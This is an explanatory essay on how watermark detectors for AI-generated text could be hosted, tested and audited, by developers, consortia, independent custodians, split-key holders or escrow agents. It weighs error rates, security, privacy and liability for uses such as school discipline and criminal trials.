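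A threefold gap is realistic. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested watermark detectors with 1,000 random keys each, usually on 10,000 unmarked texts from each of a dozen collections. It found two reasons why an advertised false-positive rate of 1% can be wrong.

A detector's guaranteed false-positive rate may hold only on average across all possible keys, while a developer uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%, but a developer using one of the latter has a rate of 10%. For three of the text watermarks tested, about one key in ten had a rate above 1.5% on ordinary web text. OpenAI's textGrain did better, though some keys still had more than twice the advertised rate on several collections.

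The other reason is that some detectors have no theoretical error rate, so the developer sets the threshold using a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues did this for a SynthID-Text detector with a sample of web pages. Its false positive rate stayed at the intended 1% on similar pages, but averaged across watermark keys, it flagged more than a third of Python code samples written without the watermark. The threshold also became less accurate as the text being checked got newer than the sample.

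These figures don't measure Google's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's own detectors, because the researchers had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report and could only infer which version of SynthID-Text the companies use. The results still show why a tester needs to measure the key and version in use, on the relevant kind of text. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no figures for false positives or false negatives.

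A stricter threshold can guard against a key that happens to have a high false positive rate. If the rate averages 0.0025% over all keys, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. A developer that wants to promise a rate of 1% can therefore set its detector to a nominal 0.0025%. In tests on 1,000-token passages, this reduced detection by only a few percentage points for most text watermarks, but the reduction was larger on short passages. The method doesn't work for detectors whose threshold comes from sample texts, such as the SynthID-Text version above.

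### The developer hosts the detector and outsiders test it blind

The smallest change from current practice is to have an outside laboratory test the detector while the developer keeps both the detector and the key. The laboratory regularly sends the detector texts of known origin, mixed in with ordinary queries, and publishes the error rates.

In the invented case, the university uploads the essay to the developer's service and downloads the signed result. It looks up the laboratory's latest false positive rate for student essays of that length before deciding whether to open a case. When the student appeals, the laboratory runs the student's earlier essays and several hundred similar ones through the same version of the detector. The developer can safely tell the laboratory the exact score because the laboratory is a known tester, and it does so. But if the student says somebody forged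 the mark, only the developer can use the key to investigate.

The developer must not be able to tell which queries are tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. A developer could similarly recognise the laboratory's account and apply a different threshold to it. The laboratory could avoid this by sending texts through the accounts of several newspapers and universities, much as Houston police officers lent their names to fake cases. Anthropic and OpenAI approve each organisation that uses their text detectors, so they would need to agree to this in advance without learning which queries were tests.

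Finding suitable essays can be difficult. Essays written before ChatGPT cannot contain its watermark, but they are at least four years old, and Dao and colleagues found that age can matter. A university could add recent essays that students wrote by hand under supervision and someone then typed up.

This arrangement is cheap, creates no new copy of the key, and leaves one company responsible for the service. The laboratory needs people who understand statistics, but it doesn't need the staff or equipment to protect a valuable secret. The main weakness is that the developer still sees every essay and decides who may submit one. Knowing the error rate doesn't help a newspaper that the developer has turned away.

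### A consortium runs a shared detector

Blind tests don't help someone who has no idea which company's detector to try. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* addresses this by requiring signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They must do at least one of the following:

- adopt a public, standard access method that passes each query to the relevant detectors
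- put a publicly readable signpost in the content that says which detector to use
- run a shared detector through a consortium that any other signatory can join
- find another solution that works comparably well.

The second draft of the Code made a publicly readable mark compulsory for images, audio and video, but the final version makes it one option among several, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A mark that only points users to the right detector needs little protection from forgers, because a false one sends the query to a detector that finds nothing. If somebody removes the mark, though, the user has to try every detector.

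If the developers choose a consortium, the university submits the essay once and the shared service reports that it found a particular member's mark. The student appeals to the consortium, which must ask that member for the score, the threshold and the test results. Under the Code, each signatory remains responsible to regulators for its own compliance even if it relies on a shared detector. The student still needs to know whom to complain to if the consortium and the member blame each other, so the consortium's rules should name one body that must answer.

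#### False alarms from many detectors

The number of detectors creates a problem that no single developer can solve. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that all offer the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with a different key. Anyone checking a suspicious text would have to query a hundred systems.

A shared service could automate the queries, but it would also add up the errors. If each of 100 detectors has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked essay is

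1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.01%, and would miss more short texts. The consortium therefore has to set thresholds for its members, or use signposts so that most content goes to only one detector. Outsiders need to test the whole service as well as its parts, because each developer could accurately report a 1% false-positive rate while the shared service wrongly flagged most of what people submitted.

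#### Sharing the service without sharing the keys

Nemecek and colleagues want consortium members to share a common way to submit a text and get back a scored answer with stated error rates, while each developer keeps its own method and key. Pooling the keys would be much riskier, because a thief who broke into the consortium, or a dishonest employee there, could forge every member's mark.

A trusted authority could run the shared service instead of the developers. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, proposes such a "Centralized Verifier". The authority would first check any signed metadata. If there were none, or if the check failed, it would send the text to each participating developer's detector and show the user the results. It would never hold a key or run a watermark detector itself.

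Participants in a workshop for the study worried that a single verifier would require too much standardisation from developers. Puccetti therefore also describes a version with several trusted third parties, each of which could set its own standards. An overarching authority would decide which of them deserved trust, but people would again have to choose between several places to check, each perhaps covering only some developers.

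Any service that passes a text around has a privacy weakness, because the text might go to dozens of companies, most of which had nothing to do with it. The Code requires signatories to delete the text after checking it, and encourages methods that upload only a derivative from which nobody can recover the meaning. Until such methods are practical, a journalist with a leaked document would do better to try one or two likely developers than to send it to everyone.

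### An independent body hosts the detector and holds the key

Under full custody, the developer gives a copy of its key and detector to an organisation it doesn't control. This custodian checks the student's essay for the university on its own computers, so the developer never sees the essay or learns that anyone asked about it. If the student appeals, a separate panel can rerun the version of the detector used in the accusation and inspect the score and threshold. The panel can let the student's expert do the same under a confidentiality order. It can also use the key to investigate an allegation of forgery.

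This gives the student the strongest right to challenge the result and lets the newspaper that a developer turned away apply elsewhere. Srinivasan made an early proposal of this kind in 2024, for a body modelled on the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names. The body would keep a register of marked models and possibly run their detectors. Srinivasan thought developers would want "iron-clad guarantees" that it could keep their secrets.

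Funding a custodian would be awkward. Srinivasan suggested charging users for each query, which would also discourage attackers from trying thousands of edits. But large signatories of the Code must offer detection free, so a custodian that provided it on their behalf couldn't charge users. Puccetti argues that developers should pay in any case. If developers paid the custodian directly, it would have a reason to please them, so a common fund would be better.

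#### The case against concentrating keys

The best-known argument against giving third parties important keys concerns encryption. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other security specialists, raises three main objections to proposals that would guarantee police access to encrypted messages. Guaranteed access would undo the good practice of deleting keys straight after use. It would make systems more complex, and therefore more likely to contain faults. It would also create a concentrated target, since a thief who stole the stored keys could read everything the police could.

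A custodian holding watermark keys for 50 developers would attract more capable attackers than most of those developers do, and one break-in could make every developer's watermark worthless as evidence. "Keys Under Doormats" pointed out that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them between several holders, but that police wanted access to encrypted data too quickly for either. A public watermark detector has the same difficulty because it needs the key for every query.

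The comparison fails in other ways. Giving police a key to encrypted messages creates a way to read them that otherwise wouldn't exist. A developer's servers already use the watermark key for every token they generate, so a custodian only adds one more copy of a key that is already online in many places. A stolen encryption key can expose years of private messages, whereas a stolen watermark key lets the thief detect and forge marks but doesn't reveal anybody's conversations. It could expose customers' identities if the developer gave each of them a different key. The developer can also start using a new key the next day. *Keys Under Doormats* is therefore a good argument for several small custodians instead of one large one, but a much weaker argument against custody itself.

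#### When a key holder fails

The web has relied on independent key holders for decades. When a browser connects to a bank, it accepts the bank's certificate because a company called a certificate authority has signed it. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of people in Iran, and the security company Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses.

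DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July, cancelled the false certificates it knew of, and told nobody outside the company. The public found out at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from his browser. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, the Dutch government took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. DigiNotar had passed its audits, which fits the earlier evidence that accreditation is poor at catching concealment.

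After the DigiNotar break-in, customers could buy new certificates elsewhere, but a developer can't replace the watermark in an essay that somebody has already downloaded. A custodian's contract should therefore require it to report a suspected break-in within days, because each day of delay adds to the number of texts with unreliable watermarks.

#### What a public log could expose

Google's engineers responded to failures like DigiNotar's with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed promise to include it. Each entry affects a code computed from the whole log, so the operator can't alter or delete an old entry unnoticed. Since 2018, Chrome has required proof of logging for new certificates. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015, Google found a certificate for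 google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. Symantec said the certificate was for testing.

A detector log could list a fingerprint of each version, its threshold, its test results and the total number of queries from each type of user. If universities and courts accepted results only from logged versions, nobody could secretly change the threshold between an accusation and a hearing. The log would also show a sudden rise in queries from one police force.

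The log shouldn't include fingerprints of the essays. A fingerprint wouldn't reveal the text, but anyone who had a copy of the essay could compute the same fingerprint and find out from the log that somebody had checked it.

A log wouldn't expose a stolen key. Someone using a false web certificate has to show it to a browser, which can require proof that the certificate was logged, but someone who forges a watermark can publish the text without any such check. Logging every text that a chatbot writes would solve this problem, but it would intrude far too much on users' privacy.

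### Several holders share the key

To protect a custodian's copy of the key, a developer could divide it so that no holder can use it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7, and the arithmetic works like a clock with 11 hours, so that 12 becomes 1. The developer picks a random number, say 5, and computes three shares:

- 7 + 5 × 1 = 12, which becomes 1
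- 7 + 5 × 2 = 17, which becomes 6
- 7 + 5 × 3 = 22, which becomes 0.

The first two holders can recover the key by doubling the first share, 1, and subtracting the second, 6, which gives −4, or 7 on the clock. A holder who knows only that their share is 1 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits that share for some choice of the random number. The same method works for real keys, which are far longer.

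Custody of a detector could be split among three holders, such as a regulator, a group of universities and a digital rights organisation. To check a student's essay, a university sends it to a coordinator, and any two holders must approve the check. If the student appeals, the third holder repeats the check with one of the others. A break-in at one holder does not expose the detector, and the service continues if one of them closes.

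The weak point is the computer on which the holders reassemble the key, since a thief who controls it gets the whole key. Known cryptographic methods let holders compute a result jointly without assembling the key. But the developer would have to build the watermark around a suitable function from the start, and an 800-token essay would need about 800 joint calculations, one for each seed. The delay might be acceptable for an appeal but would probably be too long for a public service.

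ICANN already divides control of a key that helps protect the internet's domain name system. Staff can normally use it only when at least three of seven trusted volunteers take part. The volunteers meet about four times a year, whereas a public detector has to process queries all day.

Splitting the custodians' copy of the key protects the developer and the public from a careless or dishonest custodian. It doesn't restrain the developer, which still needs the whole key to mark text, and it doesn't stop the developer from misreporting its error rate.

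Researchers are looking for ways to let outsiders detect watermarks without giving them a full key. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) considers a conference that wants its senior reviewers to check submissions for AI-written text. With an ordinary detection key, the reviewers might also learn about the origin of other content, so the paper explores how to limit a detector to what its holder has authority to check. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) goes further and proposes that a trusted third party could verify watermarks without the secret key.

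### A deposited copy for set conditions

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software often ask the supplier to leave a copy of the code with an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could do the same with each version of its detector. The copy could stay offline, and the contract would say who may open it and when.

The university would check the essay with the developer's ordinary service. If the student appealed and the developer cooperated, the deposit would stay sealed. If the developer had replaced that version of the detector, closed down or refused to help, the agent would release the deposited copy to a named examiner. The examiner would run the essay through the version that flagged it, report the score to both sides and return the copy.

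The Code contains part of this idea. A signatory may retire a detector if it provides another that works at least as well and recognises older marks. If a signatory stops offering a detector it developed and does not replace it, for example because the signatory is closing, it must make the detector available to market surveillance authorities, which must keep it confidential.

This leaves three gaps. By the time the duty arises, a failing company may have no engineers left to explain its software, so depositing a copy years earlier would be safer. The authorities receive the detector to check old content "where necessary", but the Code doesn't require them to answer questions from journalists or students. A university in the middle of an appeal still needs the old version, even if the new one is better overall.

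When a developer deposits a copy of its detector, the agent should run the same 1,000 texts through the copy and the live service to check that the results are identical. Without this test, somebody might discover only at the hearing that the copy lacks a file or uses the wrong key.

### Comparing the arrangements

| | Developer hosts, outsiders test | Consortium | Independent host | Split key | Deposited copy |
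|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | No new copy of the key | Little added risk if members keep their keys | A valuable target, always online | One stolen share is useless | An extra copy, kept offline |
| Bias | Tests expose bad figures | Members may protect one another | Low, if funding is pooled | Low, if holders have different interests | Unchanged until release |
| Right to challenge | Good on error rates, poor on forgery | Depends on members' cooperation | Strongest | Strong but slow | Strong once a condition is met |
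| Competence needed | Statistics | Already available | Statistics and high security | High security at every holder | Ability to run old software |
| Privacy | Developer sees the text | Many companies may see it | Only the custodian sees it | Depends on the design | Examiner sees it only in a dispute |
| Cost | Low | Moderate, shared by members | High | High per query | Low |
| Liability | Developer | Signatories answer to regulators; unclear for the student | Needs a contract | Hardest to assign | Developer, then the examiner for its own mistakes |

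Liability needs the most care if an independent custodian hosts the detector. The AI Act holds the provider responsible for making its content detectable, but a provider can't fix a detector that somebody else runs. A workable contract might make the provider liable for the watermark and the threshold, and the custodian liable for security, uptime and running the right version. A student wrongly accused of using AI should be able to complain to either, and the two should divide any compensation between themselves.

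The arrangements also work in combination. Outsiders can blind-test a consortium's detector, and a developer that runs its own service can deposit old versions.

### Which arrangement suits which use

#### Public media checks

A fact-checker with a suspicious video needs an answer in minutes and usually doesn't know which company's system made it. A shared service that leaves the keys with developers suits this case best, preferably with signposts to the right detector, because errors add up when many detectors check the same video.

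An independent authority should handle requests to use the detector, as in Puccetti's proposal, so that no developer can turn away a newspaper it dislikes. Outsiders should blind-test the whole service. Giving the authority full custody of the keys would add risk and expense without making the answers faster or more accurate. A newsroom can also check a video in other ways, such as finding the person who filmed it, and can publicly correct a mistake.

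#### School discipline

Schools need to know a detector's error rate on their own students' writing more than they need the developer to give up the key. The developer can keep hosting the detector if an outsider tests it blind on student essays and publishes the error rates by essay length, subject and whether the writer is a native speaker. The developer should also deposit each version with a third party, to be kept for as long as students can appeal against its results.

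Even the advertised false positive rate of 1% may be too high. Srinivasan doubted that 1% would be good enough for education, and in the invented example one flag in ten is wrong at that rate. Schools could ask for a stricter threshold and accept that the detector would miss more short AI-written essays. At any threshold, they should also look at the student's drafts and talk to the student about the essay.

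#### Criminal trials

In a trial, the court can wait weeks for an answer, and a mistake could put somebody in prison for years. The court should have the deposited version that produced the result and let experts for both sides test it under a protective order. If the defendant says that somebody forged the mark, a court-appointed expert may also need the key. Splitting the deposited key is worthwhile here because the delay hardly matters. The contract could require both a court order and the agreement of two holders.

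There would probably be few such cases, so the system could be affordable even if each case were expensive. The developer's word that its detector rarely makes mistakes shouldn't be enough to convict anyone.

### What remains untested

No independent body is known to hold the key to a major chatbot's watermark, so any estimates of the security and cost of full custody are guesses. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of image watermarks, treats as an open question how to decentralise checking while protecting security and privacy. Other fields have long used split keys, but it isn't clear how fast a text detector would run if several parties had to compute its result jointly.

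The Code's interoperability deadline is two months away. If developers choose different options, people could still face several incompatible services. The Code provides for task forces on good practice, which the European Commission (2026) planned to launch in September. These task forces would be a sensible place to agree on who sets the thresholds when many detectors check the same text.

Blind testing is the easiest arrangement to try, since any university that already has access to a text detector could start this month.
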